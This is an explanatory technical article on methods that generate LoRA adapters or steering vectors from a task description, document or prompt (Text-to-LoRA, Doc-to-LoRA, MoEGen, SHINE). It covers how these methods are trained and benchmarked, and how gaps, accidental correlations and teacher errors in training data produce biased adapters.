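# Unintended Behaviour in AI Models That Are Modified According to Their Input

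## What it means to change a model according to its input

Input-conditioned modification is a family of machine-learning techniques in which one neural network, the generator, alters another, the base model, to suit each input. The base model is usually a language model, and it keeps its own weights. The generator takes in a conditioning input, which can be a task description, a document, data about a user or a single prompt, and outputs a change to the base model. The modified model then answers the user's request, called the query. The conditioning input and the query can be the same text but often aren't. For example, someone might give the generator a contract once and then ask the modified model ten questions about it.

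A generator is attractive because it can customise a model in under a second, while the ordinary method takes a dataset and a training run. But most of the modified models are created at the moment of use, so nobody has tested them. A flaw in the examples used to train the generator can appear in any of them.

### Weights, activations and the LoRA adapter

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a few dozen layers of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that training fixes. Current models have billions of them, most arranged in large rectangular grids, or matrices. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes while processing a particular text. Different inputs produce different activations from the same weights, so every language model adapts to its input in a weak sense. Input-conditioned methods go further by changing the weights according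 to the input, or by adding to the activations a vector that the model's own weights would not have produced.

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model a little further on a smaller dataset, say medical questions with good answers. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and leaves the developer with a complete new copy of the model for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, put one such copy of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, at 350 gigabytes. Their alternative, the LoRA adapter (for low-rank adaptation), freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small addition to them:

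W′ = W₀ + BA

Here W₀ is a frozen matrix with d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the same shape as W₀, so one can add the two. The rank r is small. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, which makes the adapted model identical to the base model when training begins, and they multiply BA by a constant that sets how strongly the adapter acts.

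A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 adapter for it consists of two matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, which together have 65,536 entries, or 1/256 as many as the original. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. A hundred customised versions then take about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

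In static fine-tuning, a developer trains one change on one dataset and applies it to every query. A static change can still be personalised. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes a system that trains a separate LoRA adapter for each user to rewrite AI-edited text in that person's style, but each adapter still comes from its own training run on its own data. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) selects existing adapters to suit the input. This doesn't count as generation because, although the choice varies, each adapter existed before the input arrived and somebody could have tested it.

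### One fixed change, or a function

Write θ for the base model's weights and c for the conditioning input. The contrast is then short:

- Static fine-tuning: θ + Δ, with the same Δ for every query.
- Generated changes: θ + H(c), with a new change for each c.

H is the generator. When it generates LoRA adapters, H(c) is a set of matrix pairs, one B and one A for each modified layer. *PRISP* (2026), a paper on personalisation from few examples, gives the formula in this form.

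The two also differ in what training fits. Static fine-tuning fits Δ to give the best answers on one dataset of queries and target answers. Training a generator fits the generator's own weights, φ, to give the best answers on average over many conditioning inputs, each with its own queries and targets. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) describes the result as a family of related models held in a single set of parameters. Most members of that family never appear in training. The generator produces the adapter for a new document by extrapolating from the documents in its training data, without any fitting to questions about the new document.

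Changes to activations can also be either fixed or input-dependent. A steering vector is a vector v that developers add to the activations at some layer to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way, such as making it more honest. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) write the fixed version as h + αv, where h is the activation and α is the strength. They write the input-dependent version as h + αg(x), where the function g computes a vector from the input x.

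An adapter can be partly generated from the input and partly fixed. *MoEGen* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates a new matrix A for each prompt but uses the same trained matrix B for all prompts.

### From hypernetworks to adapters for a single prompt

The idea of one network setting another's weights dates back at least to 1992, when Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "slow" network that learned to make context-dependent changes to a "fast" one. The term "hypernetwork", meaning a neural network whose output is the weights of another network, comes from *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016). Ha, Dai and Le mostly wanted to use fewer parameters, and a small hypernetwork could supply the weights for many layers of an image or sequence model. The definition does not restrict what a hypernetwork takes as input, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists task descriptions, network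 structures, class identities and random noise as possible inputs.

Adaptation from a written description came in 2021, when Ye and Ren's *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* introduced Hypter, a system built around BART, a text-to-text model of that period. They fine-tuned BART on a collection of tasks, froze it, and then trained a hypernetwork to generate small add-on modules from each task's description. A task might be the question "Are mountain bikes allowed at this national park?" together with twenty paragraphs about twenty parks. Hypter slightly improved performance on unseen tasks, raising the share that the larger BART solved to a high standard from 3.98% to 4.43%. The gain disappeared when Ye and Ren trained on only half the tasks. They attribute this to the hypernetwork learning at the level of tasks, so that each task counts as one example. A dataset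 with many questions can therefore still provide few training examples for the hypernetwork.

Researchers attempted much more with large language models. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) generates a LoRA adapter in one pass from a sentence describing a task, and *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) generates a steering vector from a written instruction. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) generates an adapter from a document, so that a model can answer questions about the text when it is no longer in its context. *HyperAlign* (2026) generates prompt-specific adapters for image generators. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) produces a separate adapter for each annotator. Annotators label examples of things like hate speech, and they frequently disagree.

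*LatentSkill* (2026) extended these methods to agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. It converts written "skills", documents explaining how to carry out a procedure, into adapters. On a benchmark of simulated household chores, it reached a 74.3% success rate on familiar task settings, against 45.7% for static adapters trained separately for each skill. The generator was first trained on about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub. Its second stage of training, which taught it how an agent should act, used records of 737 completed tasks and only eight skills. Success rates like this explain the enthusiasm for these methods, but some of the unease about them comes from training on so few skills.

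| What the generator reads | Change to weights | Change to activations |
|---|---|---|
| Task description or instruction | Hypter, from Ye and Ren; Text-to-LoRA, from Charakorn and colleagues | HyperSteer, from Sun and colleagues |
| Document | Doc-to-LoRA, from Charakorn and colleagues; *LatentSkill* | — |
| Data about a person | *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* | — |
| Single prompt | MoEGen, from Zeng and colleagues; *HyperAlign* | Input-dependent steering, as in the work of Gadgil and colleagues |

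The rows overlap. HyperSteer's best version takes both the query and the instruction as input, so it belongs partly in the bottom row. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) departs further from the scheme by using a generator that outputs a probability distribution over changes, from which the system draws one or many. The same conditioning input can therefore give the user different models.

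### Three claims about risk

The case for concern about these methods comes down to three claims:

1. A generator inherits the flaws of its training data and passes them on in changes that nobody has inspected.
2. This is a different problem from the one that flawed data causes in static fine-tuning, because the flaw can appear for some inputs and be absent for others.
3. Testing before deployment therefore has to cover the full range of conditioning inputs and queries expected in use, including rare and mismatched ones.

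The basic claim about inheritance is hardly controversial, since every trained network depends on its data. Evidence is needed to show how much of a flaw is inherited, and for which inputs.

The claim that generated updates differ from static fine-tuning is less certain, and two results from late 2026 appear to conflict on it. *Latent Merger* (2026) compares adapters from two generators, one of them Doc-to-LoRA, with adapters trained directly on the same passages. The generated adapters concentrate their effect in fewer directions, and those for different documents resemble each other much more closely, even after a correction for size. But the October paper on distributions over weight updates reports that generated updates behave much like directly trained ones when the experimenters vary which part of the network receives them. Both results can be true, because one is about the shape of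 the adapters and the other about a single design choice, and neither experiment measured bias or safety.

Generated adapters resemble one another, which partly weakens the case for very broad testing. A flaw in what all the adapters share would affect nearly every input, so a modest test would probably catch it. Flaws that depend on the particular input require testing across the whole input distribution. The need for broad testing therefore depends largely on how much flaws vary between inputs in practice.

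### What the developers say about risk

Papers in this field often include a short statement on ethics, impact or limitations, though these vary a lot. In Doc-to-LoRA's impact statement, Charakorn and colleagues write that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". In the body of the paper, however, they call safety and alignment prompts prime candidates for moving from the prompt into the weights, a use in which a faulty adapter would matter a great deal. They also suggest that their generator may have learned a "specialized but biased form" of context distillation (training a model to answer without a text as it would with the text in its context). They mean statistical rather than social bias, in that the generator may work as though later queries will concern the document.

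Other developers worry about misuse. Sun and colleagues warn that bad actors could use steering to get around a model's safety mechanisms or bias it towards misleading answers, and they recommend audits and human oversight. Gadgil and colleagues raise the same possibility. They also warn that steering can cause harm without a bad actor, because some inputs are anti-steerable, meaning that steering moves the behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended. They stress that steering methods in general share these risks.

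Statements that trace a risk to the data are rarer. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the moderate accuracy of their layer predictor, which decides where in the network to steer, to limited training data. They also exclude any layer that was never the best choice in training, and concede that this could hurt performance on unfamiliar inputs. Sun and colleagues write that their training concepts can be no better than the labels they started from, which came from GemmaScope, a public collection of features found inside Google's Gemma models. Their set-up has a further weakness, because the same OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the target answers for training and graded the results. A blind spot in that model could therefore affect both without lowering the score.

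*HyperAlign* comes closest to explicitly naming biased data. Its social impact statement warns that methods that optimise for human preferences may reinforce social biases if the preference data lack diversity. The warning is about image generators and is not supported by a measurement, and the statement concludes that the benefits outweigh the concerns.

*Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* presents the frozen base model as a safeguard, because only the hypernetwork is trained on the annotators' conflicting and sometimes objectionable labels. Freezing does protect the base model, which remains as good as it was for every other purpose. It gives less protection to people who use the modified model, because they get the base weights and the adapter together.

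The most explicit advice on testing comes from the neighbouring field of adapter selection. *LoRAWeaver* cautions that reused adapters may carry biases or errors, and that choosing the wrong adapter can amplify them. It says that evaluation across user groups, domains and kinds of failure is necessary, especially where the stakes are high. A system that picks from a pool at least has a finite list of adapters to check.

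IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), a general catalogue of AI risks, has an entry for "improper data curation", which covers incorrect labels, misinformation and contradictions in training data. The entry doesn't mention generators, but it warns that fixing problems after deployment may not be enough to guarantee proper behaviour. Generated adapters could have this problem. *LatentSkill* lets an operator convert each skill once and cache the adapter for later use, so retraining the generator on better data would not change the adapters already in the cache.

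## How adapter weights are generated from text

A system that turns text into adapter weights needs a text encoder and a generator. The encoder, usually a pretrained, frozen network, converts the text into numbers, and the generator computes the adapter weights from them. Text-to-LoRA, Doc-to-LoRA and MoEGen all work this way, but they were trained to imitate different things.

### Text-to-LoRA: from a task description

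The user of Text-to-LoRA writes a description of a task. *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives an example for maths word problems, which begins "This task challenges your problem-solving abilities through mathematical reasoning." A pretrained encoder called gte-large-en-v1.5 converts the description into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents its meaning. The generator takes this embedding and a second one that identifies a layer of the base model, and outputs A and B for that layer. It processes all the layers in one batch, so a single pass produces the complete adapter.

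Most of the generator's weights are in its output layer, because an adapter has so many entries. Charakorn and colleagues therefore built three versions with different output layers. According to The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training*, the largest has 55 million weights and produces both of the adapter's matrices, A and B, at once. A version with 34 million weights uses one output layer for both matrices, and a version with 5 million produces them one rank at a time.

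The training data come from Super-Natural Instructions, a public collection of language tasks. According to *Zhyper* (2025), a later paper that reuses the set-up, 479 tasks were left for training after eleven were kept back for evaluation and ten more datasets were removed because they overlapped with the test benchmarks. Each task came with 128 generated descriptions, or about 61,000 in total, but Ye and Ren's experience with Hypter suggests that the number of tasks is what matters. Charakorn and colleagues found that performance on unseen tasks improved as they added training tasks.

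Charakorn and colleagues trained the generator in two ways. The first was to have it copy a library of existing adapters, each made by ordinary training on one task. The generator reads the task's description, outputs an adapter, and learns to bring its output closer to the one in the library. With a library of nine adapters, they found that the copies matched the originals on the corresponding tests. The generator can also compress hundreds of adapters, though they call that compression lossy.

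The generator can instead be trained directly on task data, without a library of adapters. It outputs an adapter, the modified model answers questions from the dataset, and the training procedure measures how far its answers are from the correct ones. The error signal passes back through the frozen base model, and only the generator's weights change.

Direct training works better on tasks the generator has not met. The Decoder reports an average score of 66.3% for it, against 61.8% for copying, and says the researchers credit direct training with grouping similar tasks more effectively. Some of the gap probably comes from simple algebra. For any invertible r by r matrix M,

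BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A)

so infinitely many pairs of matrices have exactly the same effect on the base model. Two training runs on nearly identical tasks can end with similar behaviour and very different numbers. A generator that copies has to reproduce those arbitrary numbers, while one trained on answers can settle on any pair that works. *LoRAGen* describes Text-to-LoRA as resting on a hypothesis that different adapters have something in common, and a library of separately trained adapters may hide whatever that is.

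*LoRA Adapters On Tap* reports these average accuracies for the base model Mistral-7B-Instruct. The eight benchmarks are the set of ten minus one maths test and one programming test.

| Set-up | Ten benchmarks | Eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Base model, task description in the prompt | 60.6% | — |
| One static adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3% | 71.9% |
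| Text-to-LoRA | 67.7% | 73.9% |
| A separate static adapter for each benchmark | — | 75.8% |

Text-to-LoRA comes close to the separately trained adapters without any training on the benchmark tasks, but most of its improvement over the base model does not depend on the task description. On ten benchmarks it gains 11.9 points over the base model, and a single static adapter that ignores the description gains 10.5, so the description contributes the remaining 1.4 points. When *Zhyper* reran Text-to-LoRA with adapters of rank 16, the average over ten benchmarks was 66.4%, so a change of set-up can move the score by about as much as the description does.

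#### Matched, mismatched and random descriptions

Although the description contributes little on average, Charakorn and colleagues found that adapters scored lower when it didn't fit the benchmark. They varied the descriptions at test time, and take this result as a sign that the generator tailors its output to the task. The Decoder shows an example from a set of school maths problems, a question about counting sheep. The base model got it wrong, and so did the model with an adapter from a poor description. Adapters from well-matched descriptions produced the right answer, though the calculation varied with the description's wording.

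SourcePulse's *text-to-lora by SakanaAI*, a summary of the project's code repository, says that the directly trained generator can still produce "reasonable" adapters from random descriptions. The two findings are consistent if much of what the generator has learned is useful for every task, as the strong result for the single static adapter suggests. A meaningless description would then produce something like a general-purpose adapter, while a meaningful one would produce a more specialised adapter, which hurts performance if it is specialised for the wrong task.

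A bad description causes no failure that a user can see. The system still outputs an adapter, and the modified model still answers fluently, only somewhat worse. Average scores can also hide the problem. *Zhyper* tests each benchmark with three descriptions and reports the mean, so its results don't show how much the scores depend on wording.

### Doc-to-LoRA: from a document

A task description indicates the kind of work to expect, whereas a document contains facts that the adapter has to store. Charakorn and colleagues found that the published Text-to-LoRA generator could not produce adapters that store a document's facts, which they attribute to its narrow training data. Doc-to-LoRA needed a different objective and a much larger training set.

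#### The objective

The objective is context distillation. Take a document c and a query x, and let the base model answer with the document in its prompt. This is the teacher. The student is the same base model with the generated adapter and without the document. Training pushes the student's answers towards the teacher's by minimising

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ+H(c)(y | x) )

averaged over many documents and over several queries for each. Here p_θ(y | x, c) is the probability that the base model assigns to an answer y when it has both query and document, and H(c) is the generated adapter, as before. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

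KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions is zero when they are identical, and it grows quickly when the student gives a low probability to something the teacher gives a high probability. Suppose only two answers are possible and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms) if the student gives them 50% each, and about 1.76 if it gives them 10% and 90%.

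Ordinary context distillation minimises the same quantity for one document at a time, with a separate training run for each.

Charakorn and colleagues also tested whether the KL objective matters by training another version only to predict the next word of the same answers. Halfway through training, the KL version had reached 81.9% of the in-context score on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages, while the other version had reached 76.3%. They explain the gap by saying that the full distribution carries more information than a single sampled answer, because it includes the teacher's uncertainty and its second choices.

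#### The training data

Charakorn and colleagues took most of the documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They took about 900 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from it, added passages from four question-answering datasets, and dropped anything longer than 10,000 characters. This left about 3.2 million distinct texts.

Web pages don't come with questions, so Gemma 3 12B wrote ten for each page, in two rounds of five. In the second round, its prompt included the earlier questions and answers, to encourage harder questions that didn't repeat them. Charakorn and colleagues discarded Gemma 3's answers and used target answers from the much smaller base model, Gemma 2 2B, which had the page in its prompt. At every position in an answer, they recorded the scores of the 16 most likely tokens, and they trained the student to match those scores.

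#### From document to adapter

Once trained, the system produces an adapter in four steps:

1. The frozen base model processes the document, which gives one vector of activations per token at every layer.
2. For each layer, the generator takes the vectors that enter that layer and condenses them into r new vectors, where r is the rank of the adapter. It does this by cross-attention, an operation that forms weighted combinations of its inputs, so the output has the same size however long the document is.
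3. Each of the r vectors passes through output layers that turn it into one row of A and one column of B.
4. The system adds the product to the base model's weights: W′ = W + αBA, where α is a number learned separately for each layer.

In the main experiments r is 8, and the adapter changes only one matrix per layer, the "down projection" in the part of the layer that processes each token separately. The generator has 309 million trainable weights.

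Long documents require one more device. The system cuts the text into K consecutive chunks, generates an adapter for each, and stacks the matrices, which gives an adapter of rank r × K. Multiplying out the stacked matrices shows what this amounts to:

BA = B⁽¹⁾A⁽¹⁾ + B⁽²⁾A⁽²⁾ + … + B⁽ᴷ⁾A⁽ᴷ⁾

A long document is split into chunks, and its adapter is the sum of the adapters for those chunks. The generator never processes two chunks together, so if a contract defines a term in one chunk and uses it in another, the generation step does not connect the two. The modified model has to make any such connection when it answers. The main experiments use chunks of 8,000 tokens, so this affects only texts longer than that.

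#### Results

Charakorn and colleagues began with an artificial test in which they hid a four-digit number in filler text and asked the modified model for it. The generator had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, yet retrieval stayed nearly perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, five times the length that the base model can read. At 128,000 tokens, the base model needs more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory to answer, while the modified model needs less than 50 megabytes. The test is narrow, though, because the training question was identical to the test question, and in this experiment the generator trained on the correct answers, without a teacher.

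The main result on real questions is for SQuAD, where the modified model reached 82.5% of the score that the base model gets with the passage in its prompt. The score is based on word overlap with a reference answer. The base model scores 0.87 out of 1, so the modified model scores about 0.72. The base model scores similarly when a compression tool, LLMLingua-2, cuts the passage to 40% of its length, but Doc-to-LoRA removes the passage from the prompt entirely.

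The table gives results for all six benchmarks as percentages of the base model's score with the text in its prompt. Context distillation here means a separate training run for each document on 20 or 25 generated queries. (The SQuAD figure is from a different comparison in the same paper and is slightly below the headline one.)

| Benchmark | Base model with the text (raw score) | Doc-to-LoRA | Context distillation |
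|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.87 | 81.4% | 68.9% |
| DROP | 0.45 | 65.5% | 50.4% |
| ROPES | 0.75 | 90.6% | 77.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.34 | 85.7% | 74.5% |
| MultiFieldQA | 0.39 | 48.1% | 52.8% |
| QASPER | 0.38 | 53.4% | 48.0% |

The bottom three rows are for long documents of up to 32,000 tokens, while the longest training text had 2,344. On two of these, the modified model reaches only about half the in-context score, and on MultiFieldQA the slower method does better. A claim that Doc-to-LoRA generalises to long documents is therefore true for 2WikiMultihopQA but somewhat overstated for the other two.

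Doc-to-LoRA is much faster than distillation. On 2WikiMultihopQA, distillation with 25 queries took almost eight minutes per document, while Doc-to-LoRA took about a fifth of a second. More queries improve ordinary distillation, but slowly. On a sample of 100 SQuAD questions, distillation with 100 generated queries per passage reached 65.0% after more than ten minutes, against 86.6% for Doc-to-LoRA. Distillation clearly outperforms Doc-to-LoRA only when it trains on the exact question used to test it, which Charakorn and colleagues include as an upper bound. It then reaches 98.8% on the same sample.

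Some of the success on short passages might come from familiarity, because the training data included examples from SQuAD, DROP and ROPES. When Charakorn and colleagues removed these examples, scores rose slightly on SQuAD (to 83.8%) and ROPES (to 92.3%), so the method does not depend on having seen a benchmark's format. But the score on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage, fell from 65.5% to 57.4%. Doubling the adapter's rank to 16 raised the score on SQuAD to 89.6% and on DROP to 71.1%, and left ROPES about the same.

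### SHINE: more data and a wider channel

In Doc-to-LoRA, the adapter for each layer depends only on what the base model has computed up to that layer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) see this as a weakness in *SHINE*. In ordinary fine-tuning, the change to an early layer depends on what later layers do with its output, which a generator that works upwards layer by layer cannot access. They also criticise Text-to-LoRA for compressing its whole input into a single embedding.

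Liu and colleagues use the base model itself to read the document. They append trainable "memory" vectors to the document and run both through the base model, with a fixed adapter added to help it with this task. The vectors pick up information from the document at every layer. Together they contain at least as many numbers as the adapter being generated, which avoids a bottleneck. A small transformer (the type of network that language models use) then exchanges information between the memory vectors, alternately across layers and across positions, so that later layers can influence the weights for earlier ones. Finally, the system cuts the output into pieces and reshapes them into A and B matrices, with no further computation.

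SHINE is trained like language models in general, with pretraining on 6 billion tokens and then fine-tuning on questions and answers. That is several times as much text as was used to train Doc-to-LoRA, which makes it less likely that anyone has read much of the dataset. Liu and colleagues report that SHINE significantly outperformed its baselines and kept improving as they scaled it up.

### MoEGen: from a single prompt

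Text-to-LoRA and Doc-to-LoRA separate the conditioning input from the query, whereas MoEGen uses the same text for both. The name refers to "mixture of experts", a design in which a small network called a router sends each input to a few specialised parts, or experts, of a larger network. Earlier systems of this type stored a complete LoRA adapter for every expert. Zeng and colleagues store only a short vector for each, which they call an expert code.

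Their main set-up has eight codes of 32 numbers each. It modifies four matrices in every layer of the base model, those that control attention, and computes an adapter for each matrix as follows:

1. A frozen text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, turns the prompt into an embedding.
2. The router combines the embedding with a learned label for the matrix in question, and scores the eight codes.
3. It keeps the two codes with the highest scores and converts their scores into weights that add up to one.
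4. A small hypernetwork expands each of the two codes into a candidate matrix A. It builds the candidate row by row, from the code and a learned set of coordinates for that row.
5. The system averages the two candidates using the router's weights, and combines the result with the shared matrix B.

As a formula, the generated matrix for one position in the base model is

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂

where the prompt determines which two candidates appear and how large w₁ and w₂ are. The prompt has no other influence. The hypernetwork's inputs are the codes and the coordinates, which stop changing when training ends, so the eight candidates for each position are fixed as well. In this respect MoEGen is closer to mixing a stored set of adapters than the word "generation" suggests, and what it saves is mainly storage.

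This makes MoEGen easier to inspect than Doc-to-LoRA, in principle. A developer could compute and examine every candidate matrix before deployment. But testing every combination would be impractical, because eight codes give 28 possible pairs, and the router can choose a different pair for each of the 128 modified matrices in an 8-billion-weight Llama model.

#### Gains over static adapters

Zeng and colleagues trained MoEGen to predict the correct answers to 170,000 commonsense questions, with an extra term in the objective that discourages the router from always choosing the same codes. The questions came from the combined training sets of eight benchmarks, and they tested it on the test sets of the same benchmarks. Their results therefore measure performance on new questions from tasks in the training data, whereas Text-to-LoRA was tested on tasks outside its training data.

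| Base model | Static LoRA | Best static method | MoEGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 77.6% | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 80.8% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 87.4% | 89.1% | 89.9% |

MoEGen outperforms plain LoRA on every benchmark for all three base models, by an average of 2.5 to 7.1 points. Plain LoRA is a weak baseline here, since the best static method for each model achieves most of the same improvement. MoEGen outperforms that method by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Extra capacity doesn't explain this gain, because MoEGen trains fewer weights than the best static method for all three models.

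The advantage is larger when one system handles tasks that have little in common. Zeng and colleagues trained on a mixture of medical inference, biomedical questions, summaries of patients' questions and summaries of legislation. With LLaMA-3-8B, MoEGen averaged 61.5%, while the strongest competitor, which stores a set of full adapters and routes between them, averaged 55.3%. Plain LoRA came last. They conclude that it is hard to meet the competing requirements of four such tasks with a single static change. This is the most convincing argument in any of these papers for varying the adapter with the input.

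### Where data enter

A fault in a generated adapter could come from several places, which differ between systems.

| Point of entry | Text-to-LoRA | Doc-to-LoRA | MoEGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning inputs | Generated descriptions of 479 datasets | About 3.2 million texts, mostly educational web pages | Prompts from the training sets |
| Queries | Questions from the datasets | Mostly written by Gemma 3 12B | The same prompts |
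| Target answers | The datasets' own answers, or the weights of existing adapters | The base model's answers with the document in its prompt | The datasets' own answers |
| Teacher model | None in direct training; the existing adapters serve as one in copying | Gemma 2 2B, which is also the base model | None |
| Text encoder | gte-large-en-v1.5 | The base model | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B |

Conditioning inputs and queries can each be sound but poorly paired. For Doc-to-LoRA, Gemma 3 was instructed to write questions about the page, so the generator was rarely or never trained on questions about anything else, and its adapters lower accuracy on unrelated questions. MoEGen's training uses the same text as both conditioning input and query, so the query is never unrelated to the input.

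A system that generates adapters learns the style of its target answers as well as their content. Charakorn and colleagues compared Doc-to-LoRA with Generative Adapter, an earlier system trained on the reference answers in existing datasets, which are typically short. They measured how much of the reference answer appeared in each response, using Mistral 7B as the base model. The base model with the passage in its prompt scored 0.92, Doc-to-LoRA 0.84 and Generative Adapter 0.64. Generative Adapter still had the best combined score, which also penalised superfluous words, because its answers were so brief. Doc-to-LoRA, trained on the base model's own answers, was about as wordy as the base model.

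Training a generator to imitate a teacher model limits it to the teacher's quality. Doc-to-LoRA's objective is at its minimum when the student reproduces the teacher exactly, and nothing in it compares the answer with the document. If the teacher, Gemma 2, misreads a passage or gives a slanted answer, the objective rewards an adapter that does the same. Training a generator to copy a library of adapters has the same limitation, but the faults of the original datasets reach the generator as weights, where nobody can read them.

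The frozen encoder is the easiest of these to overlook, because others trained it on data that the generator's developers did not choose. If it gives two descriptions the same embedding, Text-to-LoRA must produce the same adapter for both, and further training of the generator cannot separate them. An encoder can also add abilities that the generator's own training data do not teach. Charakorn and colleagues retrained Doc-to-LoRA on text alone with a different encoder, Gemma 3 4B, which can process images. The score on SQuAD fell from 81.4% to 70.5%. But when they gave the encoder a photograph and asked the text-only base model which of ten objects the photograph showed, the model with the generated adapter answered correctly 75% of the time.

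## How gaps and biases in the training data reach the generated adapters

Many different functions can fit the same training data, and the one that training produces may not be the one that the generator's developers had in mind. Flaws in the data can reach the generated adapters by four routes:

1. Missing combinations: the data never pair some kind of conditioning input with some kind of query or target, so nothing determines what the generator should output for that pairing.
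2. Accidental correlations: a feature of the conditioning input happens to occur together with a target behaviour, and the generator links the two.
3. Teacher errors: target answers written by another model carry that model's mistakes and habits.
4. Flaws in existing adapters: a generator that learns to copy adapters also copies what is wrong with them.

Researchers have measured the effects of missing combinations in some detail. There is hardly any direct evidence about flaws copied from existing adapters.

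### A generator with two features

A linear generator with a single output is enough to show how a gap in the data turns into a bias. Its output is the amount by which to change the length of an answer. It reads two features of a user's message: x₁ is 1 if the message asks for brevity, and x₂ is 1 if the user writes in dialect. The output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where −1 stands for the full shortening that a request for brevity should produce, and 0 for no change. Suppose that every training message that asks for brevity is also in dialect, with target −1, and that all the others have neither feature, with target 0. The messages with neither feature teach the generator nothing, because its output for them is 0 whatever the weights are. The squared error on each of the rest is

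(w₁ + w₂ + 1)²

Any two weights that add up to −1 make this zero, and the correct pair, −1 and 0, is only one of infinitely many. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step because they enter the formula in the same way, so if both start at zero, both end at −0.5.

| Message | Intended output | Original data | With dialect messages added (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for brevity, in dialect | −1 | −1 | −1 |
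| Asks for brevity, not in dialect | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| In dialect, no request | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A dialect speaker who never asked for brevity still gets half of the full shortening, and someone who asks for brevity in the standard language gets only half. A test on held-out messages from the same source would reveal neither fault, because in those messages dialect speakers always ask for brevity and standard-language speakers never do, and the generator handles both cases perfectly.

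Adding dialect messages without a request, with target 0, forces w₂ to 0 and therefore w₁ to −1. In principle a few are enough, but gradient descent then corrects the weights slowly. If half of the messages have both features and one in a hundred is in dialect without a request, it removes the remaining error about 200 times more slowly than it fits everything else. A training run that stops early would leave some of the bias in place.

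The even split also depends on the two features being equally prominent. If the encoder represents dialect by a 3 instead of a 1, the same procedure gives the dialect speaker 90% of the full shortening and the person who asked for it in the standard language 10%. Real generators take embeddings from a frozen encoder, and their developers don't choose how strongly it represents dialect.

In this extreme case, the missing combination and the accidental correlation are the same fact about the data. A larger dataset may contain every combination, but if some are rare, the correlation remains and can still bias a generator with limited capacity or training.

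### Questions unrelated to the document

Charakorn and colleagues tested Doc-to-LoRA on questions paired with unrelated texts, a combination that its training data lacked. They replaced the passage for each SQuAD question with either the sentence "You are a useful assistant." or a Project Gutenberg book chapter of about 4,000 tokens. The generator made an adapter from the replacement text, and the modified model then had to answer the question from what the base model already knew.

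| Replacement text | Base model with the text in its prompt | Ordinary context distillation | Doc-to-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a useful assistant." | 0.201 | 0.211 | 0.096 |
| Book chapter | 0.175 | 0.203 | 0.126 |

These word-overlap scores are all low because the text does not contain the answer. Doc-to-LoRA scores 52% below the base model with the assistant sentence and 28% below it with the book chapter. Context distillation, with ten generated queries per text, scores slightly higher than the base model.

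Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the loss comes from the training data, in which every query concerned the document. Many of the templates placed around those queries also told the model to answer from a provided text. They propose adding unrelated queries to the training data. Their explanation is untested, because they did not train a second generator with such queries.

Two details of the results don't fit this explanation very well. First, ordinary context distillation also trains on queries about the text, but it lost nothing, so related queries can't be enough to cause the loss. The size of the adapters may also contribute. *Latent Merger* found that Doc-to-LoRA's adapters were between five and nine times as large as adapters fine-tuned directly on the same passages. Second, the loss was greater with the assistant sentence than with the chapter. A five-word instruction is very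 different from the web pages that the generator mostly trained on, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar conditioning input rather than from an unrelated question.

The closest thing to a later test is in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces a document-to-adapter generator called CLIK and compares it with versions of Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE retrained on the same data, with Qwen3-4B as the base model. All three learned only from questions about the passage, so all three have the suspected gap. The table gives their results on three probes, in per cent.

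| Set-up | Accuracy kept on unrelated general-knowledge questions | Accuracy on passage questions after reading the wrong passage | Answers that follow a passage contradicting a well-known fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no passage | 100 | 18.4 | 0 |
| Base model, passage in prompt | 97.8 | 17.1 | 84.7 |
| Doc-to-LoRA (retrained) | 95.6 | 16.5 | 37.9 |
| SHINE (retrained) | 95.9 | 17.4 | 39.0 |
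| CLIK | 96.4 | 17.5 | 56.1 |

The loss on unrelated questions is about 4%, compared with about half that when the passage is in the prompt. The wrong-passage probe is the closest equivalent of the original test with the book chapter. On this probe, the retrained Doc-to-LoRA scores only 0.6 points below the base model with the same wrong passage in its prompt.

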